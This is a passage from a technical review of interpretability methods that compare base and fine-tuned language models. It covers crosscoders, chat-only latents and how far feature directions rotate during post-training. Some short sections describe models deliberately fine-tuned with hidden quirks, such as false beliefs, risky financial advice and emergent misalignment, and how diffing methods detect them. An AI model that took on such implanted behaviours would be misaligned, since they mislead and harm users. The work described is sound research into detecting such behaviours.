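A chat-specific latent might have no effect on what the model writes. To check, Minder and colleagues built hybrids of the kind used in identity stitching. They inserted the base model's activation at layer 13 into the chat model's later layers, then added the contributions of a chosen set $S$ of latents:

$$x_S = x^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

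They compared the hybrid's next-token probabilities with the chat model's own using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The test text was 512 conversations with answers that the chat model had written. The gap between the unmodified hybrid and the chat model was more than three times larger over the first nine tokens they scored than over full answers. (They skipped the very first token, so these are tokens 2 to 10.)

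Replacing the base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction, which uses the whole dictionary, closed 59% of the gap over full answers and 78% over the first nine tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well. Minder and colleagues also kept the base reconstruction and added the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. This closed slightly more of the gap than the dictionary did over full answers, but much less over the first nine tokens. Much of what distinguishes the chat model later in its answers is therefore missing from the dictionary and can't be included in a count of latents.

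They then ranked the BatchTopK crosscoder's 3,176 latents by norm score and tested each half separately. Over the first nine tokens, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap, and the less chat-specific half closed 6%. The norm score didn't work for the L1 crosscoder, where the half ranked less chat-specific closed more of the gap on those tokens. Ranking the same L1 latents by latent scaling instead nearly matched the BatchTopK result.

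The 50% figure shows that about 2% of the dictionary's latents account for much of the change in how answers begin. It does not measure the effect of new features alone, because only 134 of the 1,588 latents in the top half met the chat-only cutoff. The others also had a substantial base vector. Adding only the 134 would have separated the effect of new features from that of features that post-training strengthened.

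### What the chat-only latents respond to

Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents have a clear meaning. Several relate to refusal. One is active on requests for harmful instructions, another on stereotypes about groups of people, and another after the model has already refused. Others respond to jokes, to false statements by the user, and to questions about the model's own experiences and feelings. A latent for the limits of the model's knowledge is active on "What is the current Gold price?" but not on "What determines the current Gold price?". Another tracks how much detail the user wants. It activates strongly on a request for a lengthy apple cake recipe and not at all on a request for a one-sentence recipe.

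Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with two of the refusal latents and got different kinds of refusal when they asked it how to make cheese. With the harmful-request latent added, the model responded that it couldn't provide instructions. With the stereotype latent added at five times its maximum strength, it warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases it still went on to discuss cheese-making. These examples show that the latents affect behaviour, but they were selected.

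About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on the chat template's special tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activations there. To test how much of the difference between the two models occurs at these tokens, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's real activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This closed as much of the gap between the models as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly more.

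This concentration makes "new" harder to interpret. A base model has not been trained to use a template, so it may do little at those tokens even if it represents the relevant concept elsewhere. For example, the crosscoder has two latents for false information from the user, with 16% and 48% of their activations on template tokens. The second might represent the same judgement as the first, after the chat model has carried it to the point where its answer begins. If so, subtracting the base activation at a template token would leave the whole judgement, including any part the base model had already represented at the user's words.

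### Why crosscoders favour shared latents

The L1 penalty inflates the number of chat-only latents, but the reconstruction objective tends to reduce it, because a shared latent helps reconstruct both models' activations and a chat-only latent helps reconstruct only one model's. In an example from Minder and colleagues, the objective favors a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, over a chat-specific latent that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model. When they chose the active latents separately for each model, they found more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, so the number of truly chat-specific latents did not rise.

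This bias also affects which model-specific latents survive. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to apparently unrelated texts. They reproduced the difference in frequency with artificial activations made from known features, where it appeared with 1,024 latents for 700 features and disappeared with 4,096 latents for 450. When latents are scarce, a model-specific latent has to cover more text to be learned, and it may do so by combining several features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, treats this as a case where an apparent difference between models comes partly from how the dictionary was trained.

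Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the problem by setting aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared. Each of these had the same decoder vector in both models and only 10 to 20% of the usual sparsity penalty, so they could represent much of what the models have in common. When the team then compared a smaller model resembling Claude 3 Sonnet with its tuned version, most of the remaining model-specific latents had a clear meaning, usually related to chatbot behaviour or tool use.

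A stronger remedy is to reserve some latents for each model and fix the other model's decoder vectors for those latents at zero, as Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) do in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They tested this on artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. Their crosscoder recovered more of these exclusive concepts than standard crosscoders did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also produced more false positives, including shared concepts wrongly identified as exclusive.

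They used the method on separately trained models, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They found a latent in Qwen that pushed answers towards the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama that pushed them towards American exceptionalism. But most of the supposedly exclusive latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The method also can't be used to measure how many features are exclusive, because the experimenters decide in advance how many latents to reserve for them (5% in their main experiments). In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, they found "mirror features", which are similar exclusive latents that appear for both models.

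Bias towards shared latents is most damaging when fine-tuning changes very little. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, studied ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters that researchers had fine-tuned to have one narrow quirk, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. They reserved 80% of the latents for differences between the models and added a loss that trains only these latents to predict the activation difference:

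$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|\Delta - \sum_{j \in \text{reserved}} f_j\,(d_j^{\text{tuned}} - d_j^{\text{base}})\Big\|^2.$$

Their crosscoder found a latent that controlled the quirk in all ten models, while earlier versions found one in four to six. They also ran it on two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reserved latents all scored between 0.492 and 0.506 on a scale where 0.5 means equal lengths, so the method produced no false differences.

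This null test does not cover rotation. A feature that only rotated during fine-tuning would also contribute to $\Delta$, so the Delta-Crosscoder might identify it as new.

### New features or old features in new places?

Even a crosscoder with no artefacts would have chat-only latents for some features the base model already has. In the three-text example, the accurate dictionary has a chat-only latent for text B, although the base model represents the same concept along the same direction on texts A and C. Minder and colleagues list this feature drift as a significant limitation, since a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an existing one that is now active on different text.

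Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent's chat vector and a base-only latent's base vector had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly on different texts, and in some they were almost never active together. Minder and colleagues conclude that the models encode some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts. Such features would not undermine subtraction, because their directions have not changed.

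Paired latents may also explain why Lindsey and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of base-specific and chat-specific latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this symmetry in artificial models by giving both models the same features and varying how often each feature was active in both at once. A feature that was seldom active in both at once appeared as two exclusive latents, one for each model. Giving each model its own exclusive features did not reproduce the symmetry. If the same explanation applies to real models, which remains a hypothesis, many of the differences in Claude 3 Sonnet would be changes in when a feature is active.

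In the BatchTopK crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found no close match between any chat-only latent and any latent with a norm score below 0.6, a range that includes all the shared and base-only latents. This suggests that the 134 chat-only latents are not simply copies of base-model directions. It is weaker evidence that they are new. A base-model feature that rotated by 30 degrees during chat tuning would have a cosine of 0.87 with its old direction and miss the 0.9 cutoff for a match. The dictionary may also have no latent for a concept that is rare in the base model. Refusal is a likely example of such a concept, since the larger base model Gemma 2 9B already had a working refusal direction.

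Steering the original model, from before fine-tuning, gives some evidence about whether it already responded to a direction. When Kassem and colleagues added the latent for the false baking belief to the original model, it agreed that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F. Latents from models with emergent misalignment also made the original models give harmful answers, and Kassem and colleagues infer that the misalignment direction already existed but was normally inactive. The result was less clear for a model trained to prefer cats, because the latent made the original talk about animals in general. Most of the original models were already chat-tuned, so these experiments concern what a later, narrow fine-tune adds.

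### "Shared" latents with different directions

The norm score ignores direction. If one model represents French along $(1,0)$ and the other along $(0,1)$, a crosscoder can represent both with one latent whose two vectors are equally long. The score would be 0.5 and the latent would count as shared, but subtracting one vector from the other would leave a vector 1.41 times as long as either.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) ran into this problem in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They compared an ordinary ("dense") language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. They trained the two five-layer models from separate starting points on the same billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though their two vectors had a cosine near zero.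 After Chaudhari and colleagues forced some latents to have the same vector in both models, many of the other latents whose two vectors had similar lengths still had low cosines, and some pairs pointed in exactly opposite directions.

Low cosines are expected from separately trained models, but they show that "shared" means only that a latent is active on the same tokens in both models and matters about equally to each. Testing for a shared basis also requires comparing the directions, as *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) does by sorting shared latents by the angle between their vectors.

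Base and chat models match much more closely, but how closely again depends on the crosscoder. In Gemma 2 2B, 90% of the L1 crosscoder's shared latents had a cosine above 0.9 between their base and chat vectors, but only 61% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's did. The remaining 39% are about 24,000 latents, compared with 134 chat-only ones. Even at a cosine of 0.9, subtracting one vector from another of equal length leaves a remainder 45% as long as either. If these angles are real, features that changed direction could therefore contribute far more to the activation difference than new features do.

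Some of the angles must come from the crosscoders, because the two percentages describe the same pair of models at the same layer. The percentages could also overstate the agreement, because Minder and colleagues started each latent with identical base and chat vectors. If a latent's vectors changed little in training, their cosine would stay high even if the models represented its concept in different directions.

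## When does post-training change the direction of a feature?

The angles inside a crosscoder depend partly on how its designers trained it. A more direct way to look for rotation is to estimate a concept's direction before and after a stage of training and measure the angle between the two estimates. Researchers who did this in 2026 found angles from 0.2 to 80 degrees. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in what they measured and how much training separated the estimates, and less from the training method.

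### A direction that turned while the distinction survived

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that someone else had trained further with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that favours answers scoring above the average of the model's several attempts at the same problem. Here the rewards came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Nabi's question arose from DiRL, a training method that extracts a direction for "reasoning rather than recall" once and keeps it fixed throughout reinforcement learning. Keeping it fixed is safest if training does not change the direction.

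The test set had 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions. In a first attempt, the two kinds could be told apart by prompt length alone 96.5% of the time, so Nabi matched the lengths, which reduced that accuracy to 65%. For each model, Nabi recorded the activation at the prompt's last token at each of the 28 layers and took the difference in means between the two groups.

Averaged over the layers, the old and new directions had a cosine similarity of 0.453, an angle of 63 degrees. The similarity was high in the earliest layers, fell to 0.17 around layer 15, and partly recovered later. Directions from trained probes gave almost the same average, 0.445. Yet a probe refitted on the GRPO model still separated the groups almost perfectly. Its accuracy was 99.5%, compared with 99.75% before GRPO, and the AUROC was 1.00 in both models.

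### Why a refitted probe cannot detect rotation

A new probe fitted to the chat-tuned model finds whichever direction separates the classes in that model. High accuracy therefore shows that the concept is still decodable, but not that its direction is unchanged.

Suppose the base model's activations cluster around $(5,0)$ for reasoning prompts and $(-5,0)$ for recall prompts, with a scatter of about 1 in each coordinate. Post-training moves the two clusters to $(0,5)$ and $(0,-5)$. A probe trained on the new activations separates the groups perfectly, as the old probe did on the base model. However, the two probes' directions have a cosine similarity of 0, and the old probe's output is now roughly 0 for every prompt, so its accuracy falls to chance.

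After a turn of 63 degrees instead of 90, projections onto the old direction would be about 2.3 for one group and −2.3 for the other. With the same scatter, they would still classify about 99% of prompts correctly. But subtracting the old feature from a turned feature of the same strength would leave a remainder slightly longer than the feature itself. An old probe can therefore keep working after a turn that makes subtraction useless. A fixed-direction method needs the base direction to work on the GRPO model's activations, but Nabi evaluated each direction only in its own model.

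### How much of the 63 degrees is rotation?

As with refusal, some of the angle may come from features that changed in strength, because mathematics problems differ from trivia in many ways. A classifier using only which words appeared told them apart 96% of the time. Suppose the groups differ by 4 along a "mathematical wording" direction and by 1 along a "work through this in steps" direction. If training changes the difference in means from $(4,1)$ to $(1,4)$, the cosine between the two is 0.47, close to Nabi's average, although neither feature changed direction. Some of the test prompts came from GSM8K, which also supplied the rewards, so training was especially likely to change how strongly the model responds to them.

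Nabi also measured, without using the labels, how far each prompt's activation had moved:

$$\text{drift} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(x^{\text{before}}, x^{\text{after}})\big].$$

Drift was 0.01 at the first layer and 0.51 at the last, with an average of 0.24. Nabi takes this as confirmation that the model's geometry changed broadly. It did, but drift was largest at the last layer, while the separating direction turned most in the middle layers and then partly recovered. Something other than this direction must account for much of the late drift. A constant vector added to every activation would explain it, since that raises drift but cancels out of a difference in means.

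Estimation noise can also lower the cosine between the two models' directions. Nabi does not report the cosine between directions computed from separate halves of the prompts, which would show how much noise alone lowers it. Within the base model, the difference in means and the probe's direction had an average cosine of 0.85, but only about 0.73 near layer 15, where the agreement between the models was also worst. Resampling the prompts moved Nguyen and colleagues' refusal directions by a similar amount in some layers of Qwen3-8B. Noise of that size could lower the cosine between identical directions to 0.75 but hardly to 0.17. Post-training therefore probably did change the direction substantially in the middle layers, though the 63 degrees should not be taken literally.

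Nabi, the study's only author, examined one model of 0.6 billion parameters and one checkpoint, without knowing the checkpoint's learning rate or number of training steps. Qwen publishes both a pretrained and a post-trained model of this size. If the GRPO checkpoint was trained from one and Nabi compared it with the other, the measured change would include Qwen's own post-training.

### The same method with almost no rotation

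Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, also trained a small Qwen model with GRPO on GSM8K, and found nearly the opposite. They describe a concept by the region its examples occupy, a cone cut off at a smallest and a largest distance from the origin. The cone's axis is the average direction of the examples:

$$a = \frac{\bar r}{\|\bar r\|}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{x_i}{\|x_i\|}.$$

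Axis drift is 1 minus the cosine between a concept's axis before training and its axis after training. Tang and colleagues tracked 18 concepts from the mathematics problems, including addition, percentages, dollars and minutes, at five layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mean axis drift stayed below 0.000007 at every layer, which corresponds to an angle of about 0.2 degrees.

This measure is less sensitive than a difference in means because the axis includes the large component that activations usually share. Suppose every activation has a common part of 30 along the first axis and the concept "minute" adds 3 along the second. If training turned the concept's part by a full 90 degrees, onto a third axis, the average direction would have a cosine of 0.99 with the old one, a drift of only 0.01. But a drift of 0.000007 would still correspond to a turn of only about 2 degrees in the concept's own part. If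 one of the 18 concepts accounted for all of the average drift, it would have turned by about 9 degrees, which is still far less than 63.

The spread of a few concepts around their axes did change. At layer 27, it changed by more than 0.005 for 7 of the 18 concepts, with the largest change for "minute", which fell from 0.711 to 0.594. Tang and colleagues interpret this as reinforcement learning sharpening particular concepts at particular layers. However, they define the spread by whichever of 50 examples is furthest from the axis, so one unusual occurrence of the word could produce a change like this.

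The obvious reason for the disagreement with Nabi is the amount of training. Tang and colleagues used 500 problems and 750 steps, and accuracy on new problems rose only from 51.2% to 53.6%. Training that improves the model so little is unlikely to rotate its features.

The choice of tokens may matter as much. Tang and colleagues read the activations at the words inside the problem, while Nabi read them at the end of the formatted prompt, where a model trained to reason is about to start. In the Gemma 2 2B crosscoder, many of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, so the end of a prompt is a likely place for training to have its largest effect.

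### When every concept turns by the same amount

In one of two other experiments, Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL, a model that takes images as well as text, to answer questions about pictures. They used LoRA and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method than GRPO. The axes of visual concepts barely moved in the earlier layers they checked, but the drift reached about 0.026, or 13 degrees, in the last one. That is more than sampling noise usually produces, since axes fitted to two separate sets of 50 examples at one checkpoint differed by 0.014 on average.

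The concepts they plotted at that layer, from "police" to "breakfast", all drifted by 0.018 to 0.033. If training had reorganised particular concepts, some should have moved much more than others. A shared shift would produce such uniform movement. In the example with a common part of 30, adding the same vector of length 7, at right angles to the common part, to every activation would turn every axis by about 13 degrees but leave the contrast between "police" and "breakfast" unchanged. This shift would still appear in an activation difference, but it would be easy to recognise because it would be the same vector at every token.

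The other experiment followed CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, through pretraining. Between the tenth pass through the data and the end, concept axes in its last layer turned by about 70 to 83 degrees. Pretraining can therefore change directions far more than either of the reinforcement learning runs did. This agrees with McCann's finding that a dictionary from early in Pythia's pretraining failed on the final model.

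### When a different feature becomes dominant

A change in which feature is most prominent can also look like rotation. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe. The game has only 5,478 legal positions, so they could test every one. Training raised the rate at which the best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose an optimal move from 8% to about 76%.

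The model played far better after training, but probes on the raw activations showed almost no change in what it represented. Even before training, probes perfectly identified whose turn it was and whether the game was in its early, middle or late stage. For the tactical situation, such as needing to block the opponent, the AUROC was 0.686 before training and 0.684 afterwards.

Nagar and Tan did find a change in prominence. They passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, compressed the output to two dimensions with t-SNE (a plotting method that keeps similar points close together), and scored how well the plot's main axis separated each set of classes. At layer 12, the score for whose turn it was fell from 5,285 to 316, and the score for the stage of the game rose from 274 to 2,330.

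The axis with the most variation can rotate even if no feature changes direction. Suppose the turn varies by ±10 along the first axis and the stage by ±4 along the second, and training changes these to ±3 and ±8. The axis with the most variation then rotates by 90 degrees. Subtraction would handle this case correctly, because only the strengths of the features changed.

The swap is also less clear than it looks from the scores. As a check, Nagar and Tan measured how much of the variation along the largest axis of the raw activations came from differences between classes. This share fell from 15% to 6% for the turn but stayed near 20% throughout for the stage. By this measure, the stage was already more prominent than the turn before training, so the check confirms only that the turn became less prominent.

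The reorganised layers may not determine the model's move. Nagar and Tan built 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and copied the activation at the answer position from one board to the other. Copying at layer 25 made the model play the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without copying. Copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 did not change the model's behaviour. A large activation difference in the middle layers could therefore explain little of the model's improvement.

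### DPO and five other preference methods

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* compares six methods for training three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on versions of UltraFeedback, a dataset of better and worse answers. Besides DPO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO, it tests SimPO, which resembles DPO but doesn't use a reference copy of the original model, and KTO, which learns from answers marked individually as good or bad. The paper calls the starting models "base", but they are public instruction-tuned models, so the results describe what another round of training does to a chat model. All six methods used LoRA adapters of rank 16, which also limits how the weights can change.

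They trained probes to tell preferred answers from rejected ones, and crosscoders to compare each model before and after training. The table gives the probe accuracy at each model's best layer, along with the learning rate, which sets how large each training step is:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Learning rate relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.4% | 89.0% | 76.6% | – |
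| DPO | 80.3% | 84.7% | 76.7% | 1 |
| SimPO | 84.6% | 89.1% | 76.6% | 1 |
| KTO | 95.8% | 97.0% | 92.2% | 1 |
| GRPO | 94.6% | 94.8% | 81.8% | 2 |
| PPO | 84.7% | 89.0% | 76.6% | 6 |
| ORPO | 78.6% | 85.4% | 76.9% | 10 |

According to the crosscoders, DPO rotated more of the latents shared by the two models, ORPO weakened many of them, and PPO and SimPO changed little. The experimenters attribute DPO's loss of probe accuracy to rotation. Rotation alone can't explain the loss, because a refitted probe is just as accurate after a uniform rotation, as it was in Nabi's experiment. DPO must have changed the preference signal relative to other features, for example by turning it towards something noisy or weakening it. Probe accuracy fell after DPO only in Llama and Qwen. In SmolLM, where the crosscoders for all four methods read the same layers, accuracy differed between the methods by no more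 than half a point.

The crosscoder evidence is weaker than the probe evidence. About 95% of the latents were never active, leaving roughly 1,100 working latents for Llama, of which more than 200 were active on a typical prompt. A latent that is active on a fifth of all prompts is unlikely to represent a specific concept, so the angle between its two decoder vectors is weak evidence of whether a concept's direction changed.

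The rule for sorting the latents is also odd. It uses the newly trained model's share of the combined length of the two decoder vectors, which is 0.5 if they are equally long. In 17 of the 18 runs, any latent above 0.5 counted as belonging only to the newly trained model, so a shared latent whose vector was even slightly longer in that model would drop out of the comparison of angles.

The methods differed in more than their objectives. Each crosscoder used the layers around the one where that model's probe worked best, which for Llama meant layers 12 to 14 with DPO but 24 to 26 with ORPO. ORPO also used ten times DPO's learning rate and badly damaged the Llama model, whose score on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark marked out of 10, fell from 6.33 to 2.12. A model this damaged would be expected to have weakened features whatever the objective. SimPO may have trained too gently to change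 much, since it left the probe's accuracy within 0.2 points of the starting value in all three families.

DPO and SimPO are the best-controlled comparison because they use the same data, learning rate and batch size, and nearly the same layers. The difference between their results is some evidence that the objective matters, but establishing that would take repeated runs.

### Models trained on another model's reasoning

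Supervised fine-tuning has even fewer direct measurements. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) is a study of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. Baek and Tegmark trained crosscoders on three Qwen models (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters) that DeepSeek had distilled from its large reasoning model R1. They used middle-layer activations on equal amounts of general text and R1's reasoning.

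Most latents had vectors of similar length in both models, and larger differences were rarer. The latents most specific to the distilled models included one for noticing a possible mistake, often just after the word "wait", and one for checking a calculation. When Baek and Tegmark switched off the latents that were active on words like these and had longer vectors in the distilled model, that model became much less likely to produce the words, while the base model's predictions hardly changed. Adding a single latent's vector made the distilled model repeatedly check its answer to "What is 5-1?"

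These results don't show that the latents are new. The crosscoder used the L1 penalty that created many false chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B. The ablation also covered every relevant latent whose vector was even slightly longer in the distilled model, which could include many ordinary shared latents. Baek and Tegmark compared the lengths of the vectors, not the angles between them. The nearest evidence on angles is Ward and colleagues' comparison of backtracking directions in a Llama model that DeepSeek tuned for reasoning.

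Another of their measurements does bear on rotation, though indirectly. If a model represents a relation as one fixed step, as in the "king" and "queen" example, the activations for the four words should form a parallelogram. Baek and Tegmark measured how far such groups of words depart from one:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\|E_a - E_b - E_c + E_d\|}{\sqrt{\|E_a\|^2 + \|E_b\|^2 + \|E_c\|^2 + \|E_d\|^2}}.$$

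Rotating every activation together leaves this number unchanged, but distillation changed it. At 1.5 billion parameters, the base model generally had better parallelograms, while at 14 billion the distilled model had better ones for every relation tested. Word representations must therefore have moved relative to one another, although this measure can't distinguish changes in their directions from changes in their strengths.

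Baek and Tegmark suggest that larger models gain more structure, and perhaps more unique features, from distillation. But DeepSeek built the 1.5B and 7B models from Qwen's specialised mathematics models and the 14B model from a general one. The 14B model may have changed more mainly because it had more to learn about mathematical reasoning, not because it is larger.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* doesn't give the angle between a feature's directions before and after fine-tuning either, because its frozen dictionary can't distinguish a change in direction from an increase in strength.

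### Which factors go with rotation?

The angles that researchers have reported for particular concepts, including two from earlier experiments, are:

| Model and training | Direction | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, short GRPO run | Average of 18 mathematical concepts | 0.2° |
| Qwen2-VL, PPO with LoRA | Visual concepts, last layer | About 13° |
| OLMo, post-training | Moral judgement | About 40° |
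| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning training | Backtracking | About 42° |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | Reasoning minus recall, average of all layers | About 63° |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because some are differences in means and others are average directions that include the common component. But GRPO produced both the smallest and the largest angle, so the name of the training method alone predicts very little. The evidence that the objective has an effect comes from DPO in two model families and from Nguyen and colleagues, who found different refusal directions after three training methods, one of which also used different data.

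There is better evidence that the amount of training matters. During the PPO run on Qwen2-VL, the lengths of the last layer's activations settled within 50 steps, but the concept axes kept turning. Changes were much larger in CLIP and Pythia over long stretches of pretraining. The first-generation Gemma 2B pair also fits the pattern, since its weights moved a long way and its SAEs failed to transfer. But the results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B show that the distance weights move is not a reliable proxy for the angle a feature turns. Nobody has measured one concept's direction at many points during a long post-training run while holding everything else fixed.

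The evidence conflicts on which layers change most. Experiments with averaged weights and transferred dictionaries both suggested that the middle of the network changes least, and the PPO run is consistent with this, since it moved concepts mainly in the last layer. But Nabi found that the direction turned most in the middle layers. One possible reason is that the middle layers of Qwen3-0.6B have many directions that separate reasoning from recall almost equally well, so a small change in the model could change the estimated direction a lot. The low agreement between Nabi's two methods at that depth fits this explanation. A comparison that measures several concepts at every layer would test it.

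The effect of model size is almost untested. The models with reported angles have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and they all differ from one another in training as well as size.

Whether post-training starts from a base model or a chat model may matter more than any of these factors. The main evidence is OLMo, whose moral-judgement directions rotated only once and whose refusal direction changed little after supervised fine-tuning. If that is typical, most rotation happens when a base model first becomes an assistant, and later stages mostly adjust the strength of features. That would explain why further training with four different methods barely changed the SmolLM chat model's preference signal. It would not explain Nabi's result unless that comparison also included the first round of post-training.

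## How can a model pair be tested before subtracting?

The angles that researchers have measured before and after post-training range from a fraction of a degree to more than 60, so results from other models are a poor guide to a new pair. Anyone who wants to subtract activations should test the pair at hand. These checks run from cheapest to most expensive:

| Check | What it needs | What a good result rules out | What it can miss |
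|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distance | Both sets of weights | Scrambled or heavily rewritten weights | Single features that turned |
| Cosines and norms on the same tokens | Some text run through both models | A wholesale change of coordinates or scale | Changes masked by a component that all tokens share |
| Identity map against the best rotation | The same activations and one matrix decomposition | A rotation of the whole basis | A turn in a few features |
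| Base SAE on both models | A trained SAE | Large turns in the directions that the SAE relies on | Turns of up to about 10 degrees, and weak new features |
| Cosines of known directions | Labelled prompts for each concept | A large turn in those concepts | Changes in every other concept |

### Weight distance

Comparing weights does not require running either model. Wang randomly reordered the hidden neurons in one layer of the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model without changing the layer's output, and the cosine between that layer's base and chat weights fell from about 1 to 0.002. A high cosine therefore shows that post-training kept the neurons in place.

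Two models' weights can have low similarity even when their residual stream activations are identical, because reordering an MLP's hidden neurons changes its weight matrices but not what it writes to the stream. A small distance between the weights also doesn't guarantee that the models' features match, since a weight change of less than 1% can be enough to turn one feature by 20 degrees.

Weight distance is useful for deciding which pairs need the closest testing. For example, *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed two models' weights much less than supervised fine-tuning did.

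### Cosines and norms on the same tokens

The next check is to run the same text through both models and compare the two activations at every layer and token. It is best to first set aside start tokens and other positions with extremely long activations. If the chat activations are longer by about the same factor everywhere, dividing them by that factor before subtracting removes the difference in scale. A cosine near zero between the two activations means the models don't share coordinates.

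A high cosine is much less informative. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, the cosine between Gemma 3 1B's activations before and after fine-tuning stayed above 0.96 at every layer and on every task, even though the similarity between the two models' SAE latents fell steeply.

A large component that all tokens share can hide a change here, as it can when researchers compare concept axes. For example, if the shared part has length 30 and a perpendicular, token-specific part has length 6, replacing the token-specific part with an unrelated one of the same length would still leave a cosine of $900/936 = 0.96$. Subtracting each model's average activation first would reduce the cosine to about zero. This step is worth taking, and the difference between the two averages is worth reporting separately, because a raw subtraction includes that difference at every token.

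### Does a rotation fit better than no map?

The same activations can show whether post-training rotated the whole basis. Put the base activations in a matrix $X$ and the chat activations in a matrix $Y$, with one token per row and each model's average subtracted. The unexplained variance with no map is $\|X - Y\|_F^2 / \|Y\|_F^2$. To find out whether a rotation would do better, look for the orthogonal matrix $Q$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that minimises

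$$\|XQ - Y\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^\top X^\top Y).$$

Only the last term depends on $Q$, so the task is to make the trace as large as possible. Take the singular value decomposition $X^\top Y = USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $S$ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then equals $\sum_i s_i Z_{ii}$, where $Z = V^\top Q^\top U$ is also orthogonal. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the sum is largest when $Z$ is the identity, which gives

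$$Q^* = UV^\top.$$

This is the orthogonal Procrustes solution. *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) uses it to align two versions of a network layer by layer. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) fits it on mean-centred activations, as here, and then corrects for the two averages.

For an illustrative case, let the centred base activations be $(2,0)$, $(-2,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and let the chat model turn them all by 90 degrees, to $(0,2)$, $(0,-2)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$. Then

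$$X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 8 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q^* = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The unexplained variance is 2 without a map and 0 with $Q^*$. If the rotation had been 20 degrees, the unexplained variance without a map would have been 0.12.

The fitted map always does at least as well as no map on the tokens used to fit it, so the two should be compared only on held-out tokens. A rotation in 2,304 dimensions has about 2.65 million free parameters, enough to fit a lot of noise. The held-out tokens should come from documents not used for fitting, because neighbouring tokens resemble each other.

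*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) shows what a clear failure looks like. Li and Ni trained the same image network from different random seeds and measured how reproducible each coordinate was across seeds, with 1 meaning perfectly reproducible. Fitting a Procrustes map on half of the test images raised average reproducibility on the other half from 0.003 to 0.813. If a map improved the match between a base and chat model by anything like this much, subtracting their raw activations would be pointless.

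For a chat model, the error is more likely to be similar with and without the map. That rules out a rotation of the whole basis, but the remaining error could come from new features, changed strengths or a few features that turned separately. For example, if one feature accounts for 1% of the variance and turns by 20 degrees, the error without the map rises by only 0.12% of the variance, which is too small to notice.

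The size of the leftover error is also a poor measure of its importance. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared separately trained language models and found that, at one layer, the error after a Procrustes fit had 79 to 93% of the norm of the target activations. Most of the error lay in directions that the target model barely used, and more flexible maps did not improve results on the study's retrieval test. Such an error may have little effect on behaviour, but it would still be in the activation difference.

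### A base SAE on both models

If someone has already trained an SAE on the base model, running it on both models' activations for the same text adds little compute. The text must be the same because much of the loss in earlier transfer tests came from a change in the kind of text. The comparison should include the number of active latents as well as the unexplained variance, since an SAE can keep its error low by using more latents.

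An SAE's reconstruction error can stay the same even when fine-tuning changes which latents are active together. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) found this in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, where a base SAE reconstructed Qwen3-1.7B equally well before post-training, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning.

### The noise trap in known directions

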